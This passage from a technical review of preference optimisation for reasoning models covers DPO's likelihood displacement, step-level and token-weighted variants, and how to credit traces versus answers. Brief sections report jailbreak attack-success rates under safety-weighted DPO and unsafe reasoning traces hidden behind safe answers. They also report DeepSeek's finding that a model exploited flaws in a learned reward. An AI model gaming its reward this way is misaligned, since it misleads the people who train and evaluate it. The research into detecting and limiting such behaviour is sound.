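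Chat is also a favourable test for BVPO because the answer depends little on the trace, which made up only 55% to 64% of the tokens in Zhu and colleagues' samples. In competition maths, the answer depends much more on the trace. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group), the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 74% of AIME problems when it reasoned first and 17% when its thinking block was empty. An empty-trace gradient for such problems comes mostly from failed attempts, and its bias could be large.

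The same experiments give a reason to expect less bias. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, always with an empty thinking block. Its accuracy in this mode rose from 17% to 43%, while its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many reflective words, such as "wait". The researchers then found a small component of the model's internal activations that differs between its thinking and non-thinking modes. Resetting that component to its original values removed 75% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from reasoning that the model could already do in its thinking mode.

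If BVPO's empty-trace loss has a similar effect, it could influence how a model reasons, which might help explain the better maths scores. But the GRPO training rewarded correct maths answers, which longer working helps a model reach. Preferences between chat answers may not have the same effect.

### Scoring the trace and the answer separately

BVPO keeps one label for the whole response, whereas Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, give the trace and the answer separate weights. To make models refuse harmful requests, they first fine-tuned them to explain why a request is or is not harmful before answering. In about 15% of the failures that remained, the trace and the answer did not match, as when sound reasoning preceded a harmful answer.

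Their method has a judge score the harmfulness of the trace, the answer and the whole response. It forms pairs from responses whose overall scores differ by more than a threshold, and uses the loss

L = w_trace × L_DPO(trace tokens) + w_answer × L_DPO(answer tokens)

w_trace = d_trace / (d_trace + d_answer), w_answer = d_answer / (d_trace + d_answer)

where each d is the difference in harmfulness between the two responses for that part. Suppose that the rejected response scores 2 for its trace and 5 for its answer, while the chosen one scores 1 for both. The differences are 1 and 4, so the trace gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8. Each part also has its own margin, which means that a long trace cannot saturate the loss on a short answer.

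The formula fails when one response has the better answer and the other has the better trace, which is the case it was meant for. If the chosen response's answer scores 4 points higher but its trace scores 1 point lower, the weights are 1.33 for the answer and −0.33 for the trace. The negative weight correctly reverses the preference between the traces, but it also leaves the loss with no lower bound. If the differences cancel exactly, the weights are undefined.

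The table compares the method with standard DPO. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged across a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success: DPO | Attack success: weighted | MMLU: DPO | MMLU: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.1% | 3.4% | 41.5% | 45.2% |
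| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | 0.6% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% | 0.9% | 41.5% | 54.7% |

The two large improvements in safety come mainly from requests in other languages, where attack success fell from 26.4% to 4.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 13.4% to 1.7% for Mistral-7B. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, Llama-2-7B did slightly worse than with DPO. Mistral-7B's gain on MMLU is doubtful because Hu and colleagues report the same DPO score and standard deviation for Mistral-7B as for Llama-2-7B, which looks like a copying error.

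Mismatches between trace and answer are more common in models trained mainly to reason. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a standard set of harmful requests. In 25.2% of its responses, a safe answer followed an unsafe trace, and in 1.3% an unsafe answer followed a safe trace. Judging answers alone would miss the first group. But traces are harder to judge. Yun and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human annotators, and all six were less accurate on traces than on answers. The best, GPT-4o, fell from 90% on answers to 85% on traces, and the worst fell from 87% to 63%.

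*DeepSeek-R1* reports that one reward model scored the helpfulness of the final summary alone, to limit interference with the reasoning. Another scored the harmlessness of the whole response, because harmful content can appear anywhere in it. This division is sensible because a user gets little benefit from a helpful trace but can still misuse a dangerous one. Rewarding a trace for how it looks may also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. However, the helpfulness score still affects how the trace is trained, because GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage.

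### Whether preference training damages reasoning

BVPO's baselines are evidence against the strongest version of Wu and colleagues' argument, which is that treating all pairs alike damages long reasoning. Plain DPO used one noisy trace per answer, weighted all pairs in the usual way and trained only on chat prompts. Average maths accuracy still rose by 0.5 points for the 7B and 8B models and by 3.1 points for the 1.5B model. BVPO added another 0.9 to 1.3 points, although DPO scored higher on MATH-500 for all three models.

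This training was light, with a single epoch and a low learning rate. *Thinking LLMs* reports a large drop in GSM8K accuracy after heavier training, with ten epochs in each round. When told to give only the number, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 69.7% of the problems before preference training and 51.3% after training without thoughts. Models trained with thoughts did even worse. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were about maths, so the shortage of maths data may explain the drop better than noise from the traces does.

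DeepSeek also found that reasoning got worse when it trained for too long on a learned reward. The helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, a sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, alongside rule-based rewards for correct answers.

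## Why the probability of the preferred trace can fall

DPO's loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a correct trace by 5 and that of an incorrect one by 24. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.4, so the margin is 1.9 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.14. But the correct trace is now about 150 times less likely.

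*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. By this point DPO has cut the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.13, as if the model had nearly learned it. A saturated pair only wastes computation, but a pair that causes catastrophic displacement makes the model worse, which would be a stronger reason not to treat all pairs alike.

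### A loss that depends only on the difference

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimises DPO's loss, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. This is also easier than raising the chosen response's probability, because the loss uses log-probabilities. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Lowering the rejected response's probability by 0.05 widens the gap in log-probability by 0.69, while raising the chosen one's by 0.05 widens it by only 0.12.

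If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, training can raise the log-probability of correct traces sampled from that model by at most log(1/p) on average, the gain if the trained model never answered wrongly. For p = 0.5 the limit is 0.69, however long the traces are. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the changes in log-probability of the correct and incorrect traces to differ by 30. Nearly all of that difference must come from making incorrect traces less likely, unless the model memorises the particular correct traces in its training data.

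### Gradient entanglement

None of this forces the chosen response to lose probability. That happens because both responses share the same model, so a step that lowers one can lower the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one DPO step changes them by about

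change in log π(y_w | x) = C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) = C × (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the learning rate times β times DPO's weight, 1 − σ(m). The dot product g_w · g_l is large when the same parameter changes would raise both responses. The table gives three invented cases, with changes in units of C.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w · g_l | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
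| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin grows in every row. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, as in the second row. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, so the rejected gradient may be especially likely to be larger in verifier-labelled data, where incorrect traces are often longer.

They also analyse pairs of responses that differ in a single token. The probabilities of the tokens before the difference do not change. The chosen token at the difference becomes more probable, but the shared tokens after it become less probable. The longer the shared ending, the larger the total fall. Suppose the model gives the next shared token a probability of 0.95 in the chosen response and 0.90 in the rejected one. The upward push is proportional to 1 − 0.95 and the downward push to 1 − 0.90, so the downward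 push is larger. In the Natalia example, training on A against C would make the division sign more probable, but could make "In total she sold 48 +" less probable, even though those words are correct in both traces.

This theory assumes that the model is more confident of the shared ending after the correct token than after the incorrect one. In a small test, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when it was the single word "Positive", but lost probability when both responses continued with the same words after the label. The loss was greater when that shared ending was longer.

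Shared text cannot be the only cause, though. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt with one-word answers, and the chosen word lost probability in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proved that a chosen single-token answer does not lose probability if only the model's last layer changes, but in these runs other layers changed too.

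### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain what the pair loses. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 on their scores lowers only the last score. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The step raises each of the other scores in proportion to that response's probability, so the most likely response gains probability and the second and third lose it. *MaPPO* (2025) describes this "squeezing effect" as a loss of probability for every response except the model's most confident one.

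DPO's upward push on a chosen token offsets the squeeze when the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position. After the two traces diverge, most rejected tokens have no competing chosen token, and the squeeze can spread to similar passages in the chosen trace. It can also spread between problems. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single pair worked as intended, but a step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses.

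Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO tends to work better on a model's own responses than on another model's. Similarly, *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that the likelihood of the chosen response rose at first and later fell, as probability moved to responses that were neither chosen nor rejected, but that the effect was mild when both responses came from the model itself. Wu and colleagues' pairs come from other models, so training on them would be more prone to squeezing.

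Mathematics may be more vulnerable to this problem than chat because most possible answers to a mathematical problem are wrong, so probability lost by the preferred trace is less likely to move to another good response. Another reason may be that two solutions to the same problem often share most of their equations and wording. But many traces can lead to the right answer, so the harm depends on their total probability, which can't be inferred from the probability of the preferred trace alone.

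### From the first reports to the 99.63% finding

According to Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that chosen responses lose probability under DPO when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few edits. Pang and colleagues saw the same fall on GSM8K solutions, and added a likelihood term for the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − α × log π_θ(y_w | x) / |y_w|

With α = 1, the chosen log-probability rose. After one round of training, accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before plain DPO gave 60.3%, so a separate supervised stage did not reproduce the term's benefit. The term may still have helped for reasons other than preventing displacement.

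Razin and colleagues found clearer damage when they trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. To find the responsible pairs, they calculated a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

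Each H is the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts a response's tokens. On chat data, the probability of the preferred response fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, while edit distance predicted almost none of this fall. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term did. This is good evidence for discarding some pairs, though the data had an unusually large number of pairs in which both responses were refusals.

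In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three. The share was only 35.57% for Qwen2-0.5B on chat data, so the higher figure does not describe DPO in general. Developers also often stop after one epoch, before these later declines could happen.

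The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct responses can gain little probability, or lose some, in GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends this finding to agents that use search tools, and derives that the effect is larger when incorrect responses are improbable or resemble correct ones.

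### Remedies and their costs

The added likelihood term keeps the probability of the chosen response higher but narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the chosen and rejected log-probabilities late in training were −126 and −222 with the term (a gap of 96), and −166 and −350 without it (a gap of 184).

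Cho and colleagues show that the result also depends heavily on α. In their example, the loss behaves like DPO when α is 0.1 or less and pulls the model far from the reference when α is 10. They warn that the likelihood term dominates as the margin grows, because DPO's gradient shrinks and the likelihood term's does not. However, unlike Pang and colleagues, they do not divide this term by length. At β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes up each chosen token with a weight of 0.05. With α = 1, Pang and colleagues' term adds 0.005 per token for a 200-token solution, but only 0.0001 for a 10,000-token trace. On the longer trace, the term stays smaller than DPO's weight until the margin is about 7, so a developer would need a much larger α.

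Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response's probability falls below its reference value. Cho and colleagues object that a further fall in the rejected response's probability can cancel the penalty. They instead replace the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With an even mixture and β = 0.1, the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the chosen one. For a single pair whose loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. However, the rejected response soon contributes almost nothing to training. Once its log-probability has fallen by 5, an average of 0.0005 per token in a 10,000-token trace, the mixture has cut its contribution to the gradient by more than 99%.

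*DPO-Shift*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. In the second row of the table of gradients, setting f to 0.75 makes the chosen response's change +0.25 instead of −1, but the gap between the responses grows by 2 instead of 3. They prove that this trade-off arises whenever the gradients overlap in the usual way, and recommend an f close to 1. At f = 0.95, the chosen response's change in the example would still be −0.75. They report better chat scores than DPO's, but did not test long reasoning.

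DPO's loss is derived using a KL penalty meant to cover every possible response, but the loss contains only the responses in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also corresponds to a problem that penalises only those responses. The solutions to that problem usually lower the probability of both responses in a pair to at most 37% of their reference values. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with one that is smallest when a response's probability is unchanged from the reference. If t is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, the implicit reward becomes β × log(t) / t.

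In the Reddit experiment, this reduced the 99.63% to 4.21%. After four epochs, SquaredPO's summaries beat the reference model's 51.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for DPO's. DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, so the benefit was protection against overtraining. The formula looks less suitable for long traces. At β = 0.1, a fall of 3 in the rejected trace's log-probability gives a reward of −6.0, compared with −0.3 under DPO. In a 10,000-token trace, an average fall of only 0.0003 per token is therefore enough to saturate the pair.

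NCA, the loss that Wu and colleagues use, gives some protection against displacement. At the start of training, it pushes the chosen response up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, as DPO does. At the implicit rewards in the opening example, −0.5 and −2.4, the upward push is about ten times the downward one. Displacement is therefore a weaker reason to select pairs when training with NCA than with DPO.

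Other remedies do not change the preference loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes supervised training on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less improbable when DPO starts. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser to avoid directions in which the loss curves sharply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards useful information, and instead learn from ambiguous pairs by testing small random changes to the model.

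### Harmless displacement and long traces

Some fall in the probability of the chosen response is expected. *From r to Q* (2024) considers the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, and no change to a model can raise the average log-probability of samples it produced before the change. This is the limit log(1/p) with p = 1. The lost probability may go to responses better than either response in the pair, although the paper warns that this shift may also lead to overfitting. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, since DPO has improved many chat models despite it.

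The experiments that tracked chosen probabilities under DPO used single words, summaries, chat answers and fairly short maths solutions. No published experiment seems to have measured them on traces of thousands of tokens, so the claim that displacement damages long reasoning is an inference. The nearest evidence is in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), where raising the limit on training sequences from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens reduced the accuracy of models trained with DPO on maths traces, although those that had supervised fine-tuning first were mostly unaffected. But the longer runs reused the settings chosen for the shorter ones, and a drop in accuracy does not show that the chosen traces lost probability.

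Longer traces could make displacement worse, because they leave more room for shared text after an error. But the same total fall is less alarming in a longer trace if it is spread evenly across the tokens. A drop of 5 in log-probability lowers each token's probability by about 5% over 100 tokens, but by only 0.05% over 10,000, which would hardly change what the model writes. If the whole drop fell on one decisive token, however, that token's probability could go from 0.9 to 0.006. Researchers would have to measure which tokens lose probability and how often the model still reaches the right answer to tell these cases apart.

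## Which steps and tokens deserve the credit

Suppose a model writes a solution in 41 steps of 50 tokens each and makes a sign error in step 31. The other 40 steps are sound, although the last ten use the wrong number it produced. The final answer is wrong, so the verifier rejects all 2,050 tokens.

The tokens DPO pushes down depend on the other trace in the pair. If the model sampled the chosen trace separately, the two traces differ almost from the start, and DPO pushes down nearly all 2,050 tokens of the rejected trace. If both traces continue from the same first 30 steps, the gradients for those steps cancel, as Zhang, Du and colleagues show in *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), and DPO pushes down only the faulty step and the ten steps after it. A developer can narrow this further by pairing the faulty step with a corrected version and treating the first 30 steps as part of the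 prompt.

| Pair | Tokens DPO pushes down | Tokens in the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Two separately sampled traces | about 2,050 | 50 |
| Two traces with the same first 30 steps | 550 | 50 |
| The faulty step and its correction | 50 | 50 |

DPO pushes on each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the model, so likely tokens get smaller pushes. If the wrong sign in the rejected trace has a probability of 0.3 and a typical sound token has 0.95, the pushes are 0.7 and 0.05. But the pushes on the 2,000 tokens in the sound steps add up to 100. The chosen trace offsets some of that total, because DPO pushes up its sound steps, which may contain the same equations.

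### Comparing single steps

Lai, Tian and colleagues designed *Step-DPO* (2024) to train on the smallest of these pairs. They find the first wrong step in a solution and pair it with a correct step that continues the same prefix. If s_<k stands for the steps before step k, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(s_w | x, s_<k) / π_ref(s_w | x, s_<k)] − β log [π_θ(s_l | x, s_<k) / π_ref(s_l | x, s_<k)] )

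In the Natalia example, trace C goes wrong in its first step, so the pair consists of that step and one that divides by 2. C's correct addition is not in the pair. Pairs this short also saturate slowly, because few tokens add to the margin.

Lai and colleagues raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3% for models with over 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. The model's own corrections worked better than those by people or GPT-4, which were unlike the model's own text. Finding the error takes the most work. Xu, Mao and colleagues object in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that Step-DPO relies heavily on people or GPT-4 to find the error and ignores all the other steps.

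Zhang and colleagues built preference pairs from a model's own judgements, without outside labels. The model writes ten candidates for the next step, judges whether each is likely to help, and continues from the best five. Once this tree search reaches an answer, the steps that led to it become the chosen steps, and the alternatives at each branch become the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by an average of 4.3 points on seven question-answering, fact-checking and arithmetic datasets.

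The trained models answer 57.5 times faster than tree search because they no longer search, but generating their training data still requires it. On one dataset, Llama-2-7B did worse than the untrained model when trained on fewer than 80 questions, and needed about 120 before training helped. At 1,168 seconds of search per question, 120 questions take about 39 hours on one A100 GPU.

When Zhang and colleagues built pairs of whole paths from the same search, accuracy was 4.6% lower in relative terms than with step-level pairs. They attribute this to cancelling gradients. Cancellation keeps a sound shared prefix from being penalised, but also leaves it untrained. Pairing every step with its alternatives gives each step its own update.

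### Measuring a step by the chance of success

A step can also get credit for how much it changes the chance of a right answer. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) defines Q as the probability that a continuation from a given point succeeds. A step's advantage A is Q after the step minus Q before it, and it corresponds to δ_t in PPO. A sound but routine step has an advantage near zero.

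They prove that DPO on suitable pairs of steps with a shared prefix has the same optimum as maximising

average of Σ_k e^(A_k/β) × log π(s_k | x, s_<k)

over solutions from the model before DPO. At β = 0.1, a sign error with an advantage of −0.4 has a weight of 0.02 in this sum, a neutral step has a weight of 1, and a step that raises Q from 0.5 to 0.7 has a weight of 7.4.

Their main experiments used a simpler procedure. They sampled eight wrong solutions per question and estimated Q at every step by sampling continuations and counting a success if any of five was correct. They then cut each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest Q and paired it with a complete correct solution. In the 41-step example, the rejected response would still contain 30 sound steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover this version.

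Even so, it made two 7-billion-parameter models as accurate on GSM8K and MATH as supervised fine-tuning would have with about eight times as much synthetic data. Standard DPO on whole solutions did not beat supervised fine-tuning, even after Setlur and colleagues tuned β. But the number of tokens the method must generate rises steeply as traces gain more and longer steps. Eight traces of 41 steps need at least 1,640 continuations, or about 1.6 million tokens, for one question.

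### Further step-level methods

Other work has mostly tried to make step labels easier to obtain and to use more of the trace. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues) uses tree search to label steps automatically. *Full-Step-DPO* trains a reward model without outside labels and uses it to score every step, not just the first wrong one. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids the search for errors by generating solutions that start to go wrong at a step chosen in advance.

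Some methods change how much each step counts. *CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error explore too few of the possible solutions, and adds estimated advantages to DPO's loss. *TPO* (2024) adjusts each step's reward according to how closely the step corresponds to the one it is paired with. *GPO* (2025) concentrates training on critical steps and reports scores about 1 to 7 points above DPO's on seven tests.

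The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method for long traces in which a language model scores each step before step-wise DPO. It also covers Step-KTO, which combines feedback on steps and outcomes, and work that extends step pairs to agents. Another survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that step-aware preferences lead to more faithful reasoning than training on final answers alone. But one of its examples, Pang and colleagues' method, labels whole solutions by their final answers.

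### Weighting tokens

Token weighting keeps the whole responses but multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight before adding them up. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights from the model's internal representations. Their method, OTPO, measures the distance d_ij between chosen token i and rejected token j, and finds the transport plan Γ that minimises

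Σ_ij Γ_ij d_ij + ε₁ Σ_ij Γ_ij log Γ_ij + ε₂ × (penalty for uneven token totals)

Γ_ij is the weight of that pair of tokens. A token's weight is the sum of its row or column, and OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the length of the shorter response. Suppose each response has two tokens, and the rows for the chosen response are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). The chosen tokens' weights are 1.0 and 0.4, which become 1.43 and 0.57 after rescaling. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response therefore count more.

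OTPO raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.5 to 5.2 points over DPO in four comparisons. In the comparison with the largest gain, DPO scored 48.1%, a version with equal total weights but no transport scored 52.6%, and full OTPO scored 53.4%, so most of that gain came from correcting for length. OTPO needed little extra computation, but the distance matrix for two 10,000-token traces has 100 million entries.

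Li, Huzhang and colleagues give more weight to shared content because they expect it to be the part that answers the question. In a pair of maths traces, however, the shared content is often correct, and the error is where the traces differ. A wrong sign may still get a high weight if its representation is close to that of the right one. Their tests were on chat and summaries, so they cannot establish whether this weighting suits maths traces.

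Another token-weighted method, cDPO, estimates which tokens in a wrong solution are critical and penalises those. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai et al., 2026) used it as a baseline. Across four models, cDPO scored 0.2 to 5.1 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, but 1.2 points lower on MATH-500 for two of them.

### Giving each segment its own loss

Oi and colleagues' own method, ADPO, splits both responses into the same number of segments and gives each pair of segments a separate loss:

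L_ADPO = −Σ_i log σ(β S_w,i − β S_l,i)

Here S_w,i and S_l,i are the sums of the token log-ratios in segment i of the chosen and rejected responses. With one segment, this is DPO. Each segment has its own margin, so a long trace saturates much more slowly. The two 10,000-token traces with a DPO margin of 20 would have a margin of about 0.08 and a gradient weight of 0.48 in each of 256 segments.

ADPO compares segments by position, whatever they contain, so it does not identify which one contains the slip. It may even penalise sound steps more than DPO does. In DPO, a large fall in the probability of the slip reduces the gradient for the whole pair, whereas in ADPO the other segments keep their own gradients.

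Across the four models, all trained on GSM8K, ADPO with 256 segments beat DPO by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 3.0 points on MATH-500. ADPO needs no extra labels, and Oi and colleagues report that it adds little computation. With only two or 16 segments, it sometimes did worse than DPO. GSM8K solutions are so short that each of the 256 segments is roughly one token, while in a 10,000-token trace each would be about 39 tokens.

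### Scoring steps by their gradients

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, score a step by asking whether training on it would move the model in the same direction as training on the answer:

score of step k = α × cos(g_k, g_answer) + (1 − α) × cos(g_k, g_earlier)

Each g is a gradient, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way. The second term compares the step with the average of the earlier steps, and α is 0.7. Computing full gradients for every step would take a lot of compute, so GRACE uses a proxy that needs only a forward pass. For each token, it calculates how the loss would change with the model's last internal vector, then averages over the step.

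GRACE selects traces for supervised fine-tuning and has not been applied to preference pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues averaged the step scores in each trace and trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the top 20% of a large set of visual maths problems. The model averaged 108.8% of the performance achieved by training on all the data, compared with 101.4% for a random 20%. About three-quarters of that lead comes from two scores on one benchmark, MathVision. Scoring the data took 6.5 hours on one computing node.

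The proxy's success does not confirm the theory behind it. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy with compressed versions of the real gradients, performance fell to 98.3%, below random selection. Averaging scores across a trace also hides isolated errors. If 40 sound steps score 0.5 and one faulty step scores −0.5, the trace's average falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. Training then uses the whole trace, including the faulty step.

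### Whether DPO already learns which tokens matter

A label on the whole trace need not give every token the same credit. *From r to Q* shows that DPO's usual loss also fits a model of token-level rewards. For any such rewards r_t, the optimal model satisfies

β log [π_opt(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)] = r_t + V_t+1 − V_t

where V_t is the expected future reward before token t, allowing for the KL penalty. If the only reward comes at the end, the right-hand side for every earlier token is the change in expected reward. When DPO adds up the tokens, all the intermediate values cancel, and the value at the prompt is the same for both responses. With reliable preferences over every possible response, only one model would fit the data. Its implicit reward would be strongly negative at the sign error and close to zero on routine steps.

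The direct evidence is one example, a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The researchers changed the salary in the summary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave the altered words different rewards from the correct ones, while the rewards for the other words changed little. The paper describes this as a qualitative result and calls for a larger study.

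Real datasets contain only a few of the possible responses, and the loss for each pair depends only on the sums of the token log-probability changes in its two responses. At β = 0.1, the rejected trace in the opening example gets an implicit reward of −3 whether the log-probability of the wrong sign alone falls by 30 or every token's log-probability falls by about 0.015. Determining which of these changes is right requires other pairs.

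Suppose a type of correct step appears equally often in chosen and rejected traces, while a particular error appears only in rejected ones. In a single pair, DPO may push both down equally. Over 100 pairs, the error is pushed down 100 times, but the pushes on the correct step mostly cancel, typically leaving a net of about ten in one direction. This averaging works only for steps that recur, and much of a long trace is specific to its problem. The model must also treat different wordings of a step alike. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives that the effect of one token's update on another token's implicit reward depends partly on whether the two tokens are identical.

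Setlur and colleagues ran the best available test on reasoning. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, their per-step method raised the chance of success at every step, while standard DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps. This is evidence against the idea that DPO assigns credit to the right steps by itself, but likelihood displacement could also explain DPO's poor result. Pang and colleagues made large gains with whole-solution pairs after adding a likelihood term, and online DPO on whole solutions matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

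So whole-trace labels can teach reasoning, at least on fairly short solutions and with enough varied pairs. Wu and colleagues have only a few thousand pairs of much longer traces, so errors in credit are less likely to average out, and discarding pairs makes this even less likely. *Step-Controlled DPO* suggests that better pairs can help without a new loss function. In its qualitative comparison, a model trained on solutions with errors at known steps was better at identifying mistakes than one trained with ordinary DPO.

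### Finding and labelling the steps

Step-level methods need to know where each step begins. Zhang and colleagues prompted their models to number the steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses graded scores for whole traces in its own method, but it also ran Step-DPO as a baseline and trained its step labeller on explicitly step-by-step solutions because their boundaries were clearest. Long reasoning traces often have no such markers, and a single thought may run over several paragraphs. A faulty segment contains many sound tokens if the segments are too long, and estimating the value of each segment takes a lot of compute if they are too short.

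Labels based on sampled continuations also depend on the model's ability. If the model succeeds only 2% of the time from a sound prefix, all eight sampled continuations will fail 85% of the time, and the sound steps will look no better than the mistaken one. The labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where sound steps are most worth reinforcing.

### Errors that the model corrects

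Now suppose the model notices the sign error at step 35, corrects it and reaches the right answer. Q falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at the error and rises to 0.8 at the correction. The verifier accepts the trace, so it can serve as a chosen response.

| Method | Error at step 31 | Correction at step 35 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the whole trace | pushes it up | pushes it up |
| A pair built around the first error | pushes it down | does not train it |
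| Per-step advantage | −0.4 | +0.6 |

When a preferred trace contains an error and its correction, DPO reinforces both. Training only on first errors avoids this, but gives the model no practice at recovering from mistakes. Recovery may matter more in long traces, where there are more chances to make a mistake.

Advantages distinguish the two steps if the estimates are accurate. If the model recovers from an error half the time, at least one of five continuations succeeds 97% of the time, and the error looks almost harmless. Setlur and colleagues explain that a spurious step can get a high estimated advantage if the model often reaches the right answer after it. Training then makes the step more common, which can raise its estimated advantage further.

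Whether to penalise a recoverable error depends on the goal, because the error wastes tokens but may not reduce accuracy. The same is true of an approach the model tries and abandons. A judge that checks each step for correctness may reject the failed attempt even if it helped the model find the right method.

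## How large the quality gap in a pair should be

DPO trains a model on the difference between two responses, so developers can influence what the model learns by choosing how different the responses are. They can do this without changing the loss or finding the faulty step in the reasoning.

### The quality gap and the margin

The quality gap in a pair is how much better the chosen response is by an outside measure, such as a reward model's score. Suppose a judge gives trace A in the Natalia example 5 points, B 3 points and C 1 point. The gap is 2 for A and B and 4 for A and C. These gaps stay fixed during training, but each pair's margin changes with every update because it depends on the model being trained.

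Standard DPO does not use the size of the quality gap, but the gap can still affect training. A model often learns quickly to tell two very different responses apart, and the pair then contributes little to the gradient. But the gap does not determine the implicit reward margin. The margin is negative if training has moved the model the wrong way on a pair, even one with a large gap, and it can be large for a pair with almost no gap if the model has memorised it.

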